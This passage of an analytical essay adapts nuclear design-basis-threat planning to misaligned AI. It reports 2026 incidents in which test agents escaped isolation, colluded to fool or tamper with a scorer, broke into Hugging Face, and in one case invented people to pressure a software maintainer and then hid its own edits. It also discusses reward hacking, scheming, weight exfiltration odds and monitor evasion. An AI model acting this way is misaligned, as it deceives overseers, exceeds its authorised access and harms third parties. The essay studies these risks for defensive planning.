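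Requiring two people to work together can add less protection than it appears to. If one employee in 1,000 would commit sabotage and pairs are chosen at random, both members would be willing in only about one pair in a million. The odds are higher if an insider can choose his partner or arrange to work with a friend. The protection also depends on an honest partner paying attention, which is harder after years without an incident.

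### Germanwings 9525

In aviation, a protection against outsiders helped an insider. After September 2001, regulators required stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Cabin crew could enter with an emergency code if the pilots collapsed, but a person in the cockpit could override the code, in case hijackers forced someone to reveal it.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain detected the attack during the descent, which lasted about ten minutes, and tried to break in. But the cockpit door, which was meant to delay attackers, held and gave Lubitz time to complete the attack.

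France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2016 final report that Lubitz had practised selecting a very low altitude on the outward flight that morning, while he was alone in the cockpit. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for a possible psychosis, but none of the doctors treating him had told the aviation authorities or the airline. The BEA thought that medical confidentiality and pilots' fear of losing their licences had both contributed to this. It recommended clearer rules on when doctors should report a danger to the public, and more support for pilots who become ill.

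After the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and several German airlines dropped the rule the following year. A flight attendant who replaces a pilot for a few minutes might open the door or deter the remaining pilot, but might not recognise a dangerous change to the controls or be able to overpower him. Swapping places may also keep the door open for longer, and it gives more people access to the cockpit.

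The crash does not show that the stronger doors were a mistake. Nobody can count the hijackings they prevented or deterred. A door that the crew could always open from outside would have helped the captain, but would also help a hijacker who obtained the code.

Locking a vital area at a nuclear plant creates a similar problem, because operators or firefighters may need to enter it in an emergency. The IAEA advises keeping the number of entrances to a minimum while allowing for emergencies, and the American rules of 2009 require plants to ensure that security measures do not compromise safety. A plant may therefore need an emergency entrance, with an alarm that sounds whenever anyone uses it and a second person who must approve its use.

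## Whether a misaligned AI should count as an adversary

Officials who write a design basis threat (DBT) begin with a list of possible adversaries. An AI developer using this method would first have to decide whether its own system belongs on the list. That depends on whether the system responds to safeguards, so the developer needs to know how the system behaves when a safeguard changes.

### One test and three cases

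Consider again the assistant that handles a shop's complaints and closes some of them unsolved. A manager starts rereading every closed complaint about refunds, but none about deliveries, and the assistant can tell which ones she rereads. What happens next depends on why it was closing complaints too early:

| Cause | What the assistant does once the manager rereads refund complaints |
|---|---|
| Plain error: it mistakes sarcasm for thanks | Makes as many mistakes about refunds and deliveries as before |
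| Reward hacking: it aims at a high count of closed complaints | Solves the refund complaints and closes more delivery complaints unsolved |
| Scheming: it wants to keep its job so that it can pursue other aims later | Solves both kinds while anyone seems to be paying attention |

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. When the manager sees the refund complaints improve, she would be wrong to conclude that deliveries have improved too, because the assistant has responded to her safeguard by changing where the bad closures happen. A pump with worn bearings could not change where it fails in response to a safeguard. Reward hacking therefore breaks the non-adversarial assumption, even without any malice.

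The test is worse at separating reward hacking from scheming, because both respond to the safeguard. But a schemer will accept a lower count today to avoid suspicion, which a reward hacker has no reason to do. A manager who reads only refund complaints would see the same good work from both.

A system may not even need to notice the safeguard. Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries different actions and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an assistant in training tries 100 kinds of shortcut equally often. An automatic check always catches 99 of them and always misses the other, so it misses 1% of shortcuts. Each round of training halves the frequency of the kinds that the check catches and doesn't change the frequency of the missed kind. After ten rounds, the assistant takes about 99% fewer shortcuts, so the check was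 useful, but it now misses about 91% of those that remain. The original 1% has become a self-defeating estimate even though no attacker read it. In practice the result would probably be worse, since the training would reward the missed kind and make it more common.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

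### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each assigned to attack a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of its own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

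OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

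Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had accidentally included targets that nobody could break in the required way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would study their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to find out how the scorer worked, to deceive it or to alter the records it would read.

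OpenAI was not using any such check, but the agents had organised a large research effort against it. Their behaviour therefore depended on which safeguards they believed were in place.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

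In July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the problem they had been given. Fortune added that they may not have considered their actions cheating. The transcripts contradict that suggestion. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one went on because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. A few held back. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be manipulation. Across all the transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

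Reward hacking explains most of this, but not all. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that unless it thought the score was already lost. Many of the volunteers did think so, but at least one still had a very large budget left and hesitated before agreeing.

### The British tests

Later in July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had a similar experience with models from two companies. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

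Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. That implies Mythos 5 exceeded its remit in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, against one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would exceed its remit elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

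In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

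This goes further than what investigators found at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) notes that those agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They worked mainly against the scorer. In the British tests, the agent tried to deceive a human reviewer who stood in its way.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because that had not previously seemed necessary. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. These mistakes explain part of the behaviour, but in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue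 again* points out that the agents used access the testers had left open and did not break out of AISI's sandbox, the sealed environment for such tests.

### After the repairs

OpenAI tried to correct the behaviour in its next model and built a test based on the July attack. The test measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public version's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did.

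That is a large improvement, but it comes from the developer's own test of a failure it already knew about. A score of zero also doesn't rule out some failures. If the test had 100 trials, for example, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

### No sign yet of a stable hidden aim

None of these incidents shows that a model has an aim of its own that persists across tasks and is hidden from its developers. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their reasoning, which developers could read, stated this at length. They made little effort to alter that reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen it, whereas a model competently hiding an aim would presumably have been more careful.

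But the search for hidden aims was limited. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they say are often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They say their scans cannot rule out stronger cases of deception, especially if there were few.

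Some evidence also suggests that reward hacking can lead to something more like scheming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave one of Anthropic's models documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. But it makes reward hacking a worse sign than the complaints example suggests.

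### The argument for assuming an adversary

The case for treating an AI system as an adversary has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accident analysis is valid only if the hazard does not respond to the safeguards.
2. A capable misaligned AI might respond to them.
3. Developers cannot yet rule out that their systems are misaligned.
4. Safety plans should therefore assume an adversary.

Each step has serious critics, and the argument comes out narrower than it went in.

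### Does accident analysis fail when the hazard responds?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to hold even if the AI is trying to subvert them. He thinks safety engineering is mostly not adversarial, and that protection against disloyal insiders is a closer model for his work. But he also thinks safety engineers are the most methodical at arguing that a system is unlikely to fail, and says insider protection has no comparable way to show that its measures are sufficient.

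William Young and Nancy Leveson would reject the choice between the two fields. *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014) describes their method, STPA-Sec, which considers attackers only late in the analysis. The analysts first agree on which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part. For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon. They then look for causes, which may be accidental or deliberate.

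Their example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. The loss is a broken centrifuge, and the dangerous command is to speed up a centrifuge already at its maximum speed. An operator might give that command because a gauge is faulty or because an attacker has falsified the reading. Either way, a separate device that physically limits the speed would prevent the damage. The engineer can install it without deciding whether the threat is an accident or an attack.

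This approach suits AI well because a developer can apply it before anyone has determined the system's goals. If an agent has no access to customers' records, it can't leak them by mistake or on purpose. But someone still has to decide how strong the limit must be. OpenAI had limited its agents in this way by isolating them, and they got around the isolation. A speed limiter that is adequate against a faulty gauge may not be adequate against someone who can reprogram the limiter, so deciding this requires assumptions about the attacker.

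Khlaaf and Myers West want developers to meet numerical thresholds for specific uses. Safety engineers already have a scale of such thresholds, called *safety integrity levels*. At the lowest level, a protective function may fail in up to one in 10 of the cases where it is needed, and at the highest, in up to one in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that developers instead claim, for example, that a model will not try to undermine safety measures, without giving a number or defining "undermine".

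They are right that such a claim is hard to check. But a number would need the right tests to support it. To be 95% confident that a check fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an engineer needs about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. That would be strong evidence for a pump, but for a check on an AI system it would be strong evidence only about actions like those tested, and a system that responds to the check may switch to other actions.

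The same difficulty affects the approach of Feakins and colleagues, who also want AI developers to use established assurance methods. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests for scheming, used a training technique to cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat this as an ordinary reduction in risk, after which the developer decides whether to accept what remains. The reduction is valuable. But while a pump's failures are spread roughly evenly over its work, the remaining scheming may be concentrated where the system expects no one to look. A system that recognises tests could also score below 1% for that reason alone.

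The premise is therefore too broad. A responsive hazard invalidates failure rates that engineers measured before it could respond, but it does not invalidate the diagrams, lists of losses or physical limits of accident analysis.

### Would a misaligned AI respond?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, urges developers to think like security engineers. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, disputed the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that security is difficult because an intelligent opponent looks for any flaw, and that machine learning has no inherent adversary. He also observed that researchers can often change or combine parts of a machine learning system and still get something that works, whereas a single flaw can undo a security system.

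Pope's description fits much of machine learning. A model learning to label photographs, for example, is not looking for gaps. The description fits less well when developers give a model a goal, tools and several days to work, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Nobody put an adversary into that test, but hundreds of agents still searched for flaws in the scorer. However, the agents were trying to get past obstacles to a task, and the investigators did not find them resisting their own training, which was the main subject of Pope's dispute with Yudkowsky. A developer can still accept Pope's advice about choosing training methods while rejecting it for agents working on tasks.

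OpenAI has given a different reason to doubt that such behaviour matters in ordinary use. It says that, based on retrospective testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. AISI had also turned off the usual filters. Perhaps both organisations found adversaries only because they had removed the safeguards that normally restrain the models.

That may well be true of these particular attacks. But a retrospective test is weak evidence about a hazard that responds to safeguards. A test that replays the agents' actions can show that the safeguards would have blocked those actions, but not what the agents would have tried next. For example, agents' activity caused an outage at OpenAI earlier that month, on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, repaired a weakness that agents had exploited and replaced the affected system, which also erased the messages that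 agents had been leaving for one another. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were communicating again by the evening of 8 July.

These were new agents with no memory of the first message board, so they were not taking revenge for the repair or adapting to it. The repair would have been enough for a burst pipe, but these agents had similar tasks and a similar reason to look for help, and they found another way to get it.

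### Can developers rule misalignment out?

The claim that developers cannot rule out misalignment is the easiest premise to defend, so a critic may suspect that it proves too much. Nobody can rule out that a bank's accounting software has hidden goals either. Khlaaf and Myers West object to what they call the speculative ascription of autonomy to AI models, and worry that companies use unverifiable claims about a model's "intent" to avoid the duller work of showing that a product is safe for a particular use.

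This 2025 criticism has lost some of its force, because models are now known to exceed their instructions, at least in tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the possibility is real, but nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period. OpenAI concluded that the July attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months earlier.

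"Cannot rule out" is still too weak to justify any particular amount of spending. Suppose that planning for an adversary costs $10 million more than planning for accidents, and prevents a loss of $1 billion if the system is adversarial. The extra money is well spent if the chance that the system is adversarial is above 1%. If the plan would prevent only half of such losses, the chance has to be above 2%. A developer who can say only that the chance is not zero has not shown that it exceeds either figure.

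The IAEA cautions against leaving a highly capable group out of a DBT, even if the group has no known wish to attack. The same caution applies to AI because it is based on capability. If tests can show that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, its aims matter much less, and a developer can reasonably treat it as faulty equipment. If the system can get into another company's servers, the developer needs a better reason to treat it that way than the fact that it has not admitted to harmful aims.

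### How much of an adversary?

With these corrections, the argument supports the conclusion that if an AI system is capable enough to do serious harm, its developer should assume that it may look for ways around any safeguard between it and its goal. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for this assumption. The assumption does not require the system to be malicious or to have aims that last longer than a task.

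Treating the AI as a schemer requires a stronger assumption, and there is less evidence for it. A schemer might sabotage work that it had no immediate reason to sabotage, or behave perfectly for months. Protecting against this takes more resources, because the developer can no longer rely on bad behaviour to appear where the AI has something obvious to gain. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm the system could do. I expect the answer to differ between a complaints assistant and a system that writes its successor's code.

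### Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky, whom Pope criticised for thinking too much like a security engineer, has his own reason to be wary of the conclusion. His *non-adversarial principle* holds that developers should never build a system that searches for ways to defeat their safeguards and then try to stop it from succeeding. If such a search is running, they have made a serious mistake, even if it finds nothing. A sufficiently capable system may find a way past the safeguards that they did not foresee, so they should aim for one that is not motivated to get past them.

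By this standard, the tests at OpenAI had failed before any agent reached Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents were looking for a way to fool the scorer. A developer who followed the principle would treat every attempted workaround, including those a safeguard blocked, as a finding about the model, and would want to know why training had produced a model that made such attempts. Someone who thinks only in terms of attack and defence might count a blocked attempt as a success and not investigate it.

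The principle concerns what to build, but a safety plan also has to cover the possibility that the builders have failed. Yudkowsky describes a system's lack of any wish to do harm as the first line of defence, which leaves room for others. The principle conflicts with planning for failure only if a developer uses strong containment as an excuse to run a system that it believes to be hostile. Nuclear operators avoid the equivalent mistake with insiders by trying to hire trustworthy people as well as keeping the two-person rule.

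### Can the assumption make itself true?

Another worry is that calling AI systems adversaries might help to make them adversaries. Language models learn from text that includes predictions that AI will deceive people and fight them for control. In *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner suggested that a model might learn from such predictions how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. A published DBT that listed an AI system among the attackers would add to the text that presents AI as an adversary.

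Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote two sets of artificial documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one claiming that it often engages in reward hacking and the other that it rarely does. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users, and in some settings they reasoned deceptively or tampered with the tests of their own work. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most severe of these behaviours.

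In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened but did not eliminate these effects.

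The models were small by current standards, and a model's answers about imagined situations may not match what it does with real tools. Even so, the two experiments had consistent results, and the favourable documents had a large effect. These results support choosing training data carefully, which is a much smaller concession than giving up adversarial planning. A developer can leave its threat descriptions out of the training text and add accounts of AI systems that behave well. It already has a reason to keep the details of those descriptions from the model, just as nuclear regulators keep theirs from potential attackers.

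What developers tell a model during training may matter too. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told their model that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, it kept cheating there but did not develop most of the wider misbehaviour. A security team can therefore plan for a hostile system without anyone telling the system that it is hostile.

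## Where a design basis threat fits an AI system and where it does not

A company that plans as if its AI agent might look for ways around safeguards has to specify what the agent could do. The IAEA's model DBT is a ready-made form for this. Most of the form still makes sense when the attacker is software, but some of the assumptions behind it do not.

### Filling in the form

In this invented example, a company's agent writes code and runs experiments, some of which train the company's next model. Managers have decided that they cannot accept two losses. The agent might copy its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to outside computers, or it might sabotage the training or monitoring of later models.

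In the table, "measurable" means the company can determine the entry from its own records. "Estimable" means tests can give a range, and "unknown" means the entry is an assumption.

| Attribute | Entry for the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 copies at once | Measurable |
| Funding | $100,000 of computing time a day | Measurable |
| Access | Reads most code and edits training programs, but cannot approve its own edits | Measurable |
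| Skills | Expert programmer, competent at breaking into software | Estimable |
| Knowledge of the defences | Everything published, plus any file it can open | Estimable |
| Persistence | Three days per task, though notes in shared files may last longer | Estimable |
| Influence over suppliers | Chooses some of the outside software that the company uses | Estimable |
| Tactics | Stealth and deception | Unknown |
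| Collusion between copies | Any copies that can communicate | Unknown |
| Help from people | One willing employee and several deceived ones | Unknown |
| Willingness to be shut down | Yes | Unknown |

The form's rows for vehicles, weapons and explosives stay blank unless the agent controls machinery or can pay people to act for it. The last row replaces willingness to die, since shutting down one copy may not deter an agent if its other copies carry on. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of passing a test to help the others.

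Even the measurable entries can be incomplete. Access records show what access the company has granted, but OpenAI's agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to. The company therefore needs a second entry that estimates what the agent could reach from where it starts.

The number of copies matters most if they act together. Suppose each attempt to copy the weights has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, after which staff shut down every copy. If the copies try one at a time, the chance that one succeeds before the first alarm is about 2%. If all 2,000 try at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, although about 100 alarms would go off. This assumes that the copies try different things. Copies of one model may all use the same plan, in which case they would mostly succeed or fail together.

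The IAEA's rule against combining the most extreme attributes is harder to apply to an AI system. A group of 2,000 willing saboteurs would not be a credible threat among human staff, but it might be among copies of one model, because they all had the same training. A two-person rule works for staff because two employees picked at random are very unlikely both to be saboteurs. With copies of a model, the second may be willing whenever the first is. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the model would commit sabotage, requiring two copies to agree could still leave the risk close to one in 1,000.

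However, agents do not always act alike. Many, but not all, of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One incident is not enough to reliably estimate how often agents cooperate, so the company cautiously assumes that any copies able to communicate may do so.

### What carries over

The unknown rows are mostly about what the agent would choose to do. The company can fill in the others without knowing this, just as officials can describe a group's weapons without knowing its plans. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, argues that a misaligned AI and an AI that someone is misusing will look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit". If so, most of the table also describes an agent that an intruder has hijacked.

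The American think tank CNAS (2026) also finds that many of the same tools can detect and limit both problems. But it notes that misalignment can arise from training itself, so keeping intruders away from the model is not enough.

The company also has to ignore existing safeguards when it decides which of its systems to list. If it leaves out an agent because a monitor checks everything the agent does, nothing in the document will justify keeping the monitor. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also a safeguard, although it is inside the potential attacker, so by the IAEA's reasoning the company should judge the agent's skills as if the refusals had failed.

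Permissions are a more awkward case because they are both a safeguard and part of the agent's description. An agent that cannot edit training programs is a weaker attacker than one that can. The company could reasonably include in the design basis threat whatever access the agent's job requires, as long as anyone who widens the job has to review the threat description again.

Nuclear planners assume that attackers may have inside help, and an AI agent already has inside access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) want the US government to treat AI models in sensitive roles as possible insiders. They rely on an official definition in which an insider uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security, so they don't need to settle whether an AI system intends anything. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel",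 so they may not cover the AI models that the Department of War already runs on classified networks.

The memo recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the model evades the tests and the monitoring. The government would also define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Unlike an employee, an AI system can run as 2,000 copies and be retrained overnight. Much of their evidence also comes from artificial tests, which they acknowledge may not show how models will behave at work. The recommendation still holds despite both objections, since employers restrict access to secrets without waiting for evidence against a particular employee.

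Recording exclusions in writing may be the easiest practice to copy. The company might exclude a small translation model because it failed every programming test and has no network connection. If the company records the version tested and both reasons, a team that later connects the model to the company's email can see that the exclusion no longer holds.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

AI developers already have something like a graded DBT for human attackers. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, to help companies protect model weights from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same classes to the theft of research ideas:

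| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with some expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but fewer resources |
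| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class has a matching security level. A system at level 3 can probably stop an OC3 attack, while a system at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 attacks. RAND's method has something in common with the IAEA's. RAND asked experts how feasible 38 kinds of attack would be for each class if the target were an average technology company with only commonplace protection. Unlike a DBT, in which a State chooses the attackers, RAND's method leaves the choice of class to its readers.

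The invented agent does not fit any of the classes. A hundred people working for a year put in roughly 180,000 hours, and 2,000 copies of the agent running day and night would match that in less than four days. By hours of work, the agent belongs in OC4. But it cannot break into a building, which some amateurs can, and no state intercepts phone calls for it. It also starts with better access to the company than most outside groups could expect.

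RAND puts insiders in OC3 because it assumes they have much less expertise and fewer resources than a crime syndicate, but an AI insider might have an employee's access and as many working hours as an intelligence agency. RAND's scale cannot express this mixture, because each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that one scale is a simplification, and it is a reasonable one for people, since organisations with more staff usually have more money and better equipment.

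RAND's 2024 classes were also designed for theft, so an agent that sabotages research without taking anything is outside their scope. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do count AI systems among the possible routes of attack. A coding assistant might show restricted material to an employee who is not cleared for it, or an outsider might tamper with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. In both examples, people obtain the secrets through the AI system, and OC1 to OC5 still describe those people.

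### No design basis threat for misaligned AI yet

As of October 2026, no government or developer appears to have adopted a DBT for misaligned AI, and no one appears to have published a proposal for one. Several documents come close. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommended shared databases of the methods malicious actors use to attack or misuse AI models. In that paper, the malicious actors are people who target or use the model, not the model itself.

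*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect AI systems against the most capable states (OC5). It also covers misaligned models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers, which it treats as a distinct form of insider threat. It is probably the closest existing document to a design basis threat (DBT) for AI, because it plans for both threats together. A DBT would also have to state how many copies of the model to assume, and what those copies can access and do.

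With AI developers in mind, RAND has separately studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get companies to follow security standards. That work could help a regulator enforce a threat statement for AI, but someone would have to write the statement first.

### The attacker is also the asset

A nuclear site's defences are designed for attackers who start out apart from their target. An AI agent that copies its own weights is both the attacker and the target, and the company cannot lock the agent out without losing the work it does.

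Employers have a milder version of this problem with people. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network and denied the city control over parts of it. The city needed an engineer with that kind of access, but it could have limited the damage by giving somebody else the same access.

The timing calculations for nuclear sites still apply to the theft of model weights. The most capable models take up terabytes of storage, which, as RAND notes, makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days. The limit delays a thief as a thick wall would at a nuclear site, and an alarm in the first three weeks leaves time to cut the connection.

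Sabotage may leave no time to intervene. An agent that edits training programs already has access to its target, and a harmful edit may take seconds. The company could create a delay by holding every edit for a day before using it, but this would help only if someone reviewed the edits in that time. The nuclear model therefore fits an agent that tries to escape better than it fits one that does damage from inside.

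### The developer makes the attacker

An AI developer can test and change the potential attacker, which nuclear guards cannot do. The developer can run its agent through the same situation repeatedly, examine the agent's internal workings and retrain it. The developer can also choose how capable the potential attacker is, for example by using a model that is poor at hacking for jobs that require wide access.

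This difference favours the defender, and it is the best reason to think that a DBT is too pessimistic a model for AI. How much it helps depends on how well retraining works. Pistillo and colleagues describe misalignment as an open scientific problem, and if training can produce misalignment, more training may not cure it. For example, an agent retrained after tampering with a monitor might learn to leave all monitors alone, or only the ones it recognises.

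The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it both describes the agent and pays to guard it, and an agent described as weak costs less to guard. Critics accused the American nuclear industry of influencing its DBT, but an AI company that wrote its own threat statement would control it directly. An outside body could write or check the statement instead, though it would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model.

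### An attacker who may have read the plan

Nuclear regulators try to keep the details of a DBT away from potential attackers. An AI model may have read published safety plans during training, and an agent working inside the company may be able to open unpublished ones. If it writes software for the company, it may also have written part of the monitor.

The developer can reduce this problem by controlling what the model reads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, at the second of their five security levels, that companies control the use of their research secrets as training data and share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. A company could handle its defence plans the same way and keep the agent from working on its own monitors. At the fourth level they suggest "canary traps", or deliberate misinformation. A developer might adapt this by putting a distinctive false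 detail in the plan. If the model ever repeated the detail, the developer would know the plan had leaked.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the plan, as it does at nuclear plants, and the secrecy is unlikely to be complete. The company should therefore prefer defences that work even if the agent knows about them, like the random patrols at Los Angeles airport. Suppose reviewers examine a random 5% of the agent's edits, chosen after the agent has submitted them, and recognise any harmful edit they examine. An agent that makes 50 harmful edits has only about an 8% chance of avoiding detection, even if it knows the 5% rate. An agent that makes a single harmful edit has a 95% chance, so this defence works better against slow sabotage than against one decisive act.

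### Above the upper limit

A DBT has an upper limit, and the State takes the main responsibility for any attacker who exceeds it. An AI developer has no comparable force with an agreed plan to take over if an agent exceeds the developer's threat statement. The developer may also discover this late, because it can measure a model's skills only after the model exists.

Several groups want governments to help AI companies with security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that companies may need government help to put some measures at the two highest levels in place. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants from AI companies, national security and other fields are working on a standard for the highest level.

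These efforts are mainly a response to hostile states and other outside attackers. They might also help contain an agent, since closing routes into a data centre usually closes routes out too. Even with stronger buildings, it would still be unclear who should act if an agent got out.

A nuclear operator cannot prevent stronger terrorists from existing, but an AI developer can refuse to run a model that exceeds its threat statement, or can run it without network access until the statement is updated and the defences are strengthened. The upper limit would then mark where the developer has to stop, instead of where the State takes over. This is a workable substitute only if the developer notices in time that a model exceeds the limit, and keeps to the limit even when stopping is expensive.

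### Reviews that fall behind

The IAEA suggests an interval of 12 to 18 months between reviews. If the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 8 to 23 in that time. A threat statement written for agents that can manage a two-hour task would still be in force when agents could manage tasks of 16 to 45 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, the length would grow by a factor of about three to six.

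Task length doesn't measure how well an agent can carry out an attack, so an agent that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not necessarily 23 times as likely to get past a monitor. Its chances might hardly change, or it might go from never finishing a complicated attack to finishing one regularly. The calculation shows only that the entry for skills could be badly out of date before the next scheduled review.

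A developer does not have to wait for the scheduled review, because it knows when its potential attacker changes. Nuclear regulators may learn about a terrorist group's new weapons only after the group has used them, but an AI developer decides when to introduce a new model, give it another tool or double the number of copies. It can have each of these changes trigger a review. It can also follow the IAEA's idea of agreeing extra measures in advance by automatically restricting every new model until someone has updated the threat statement.

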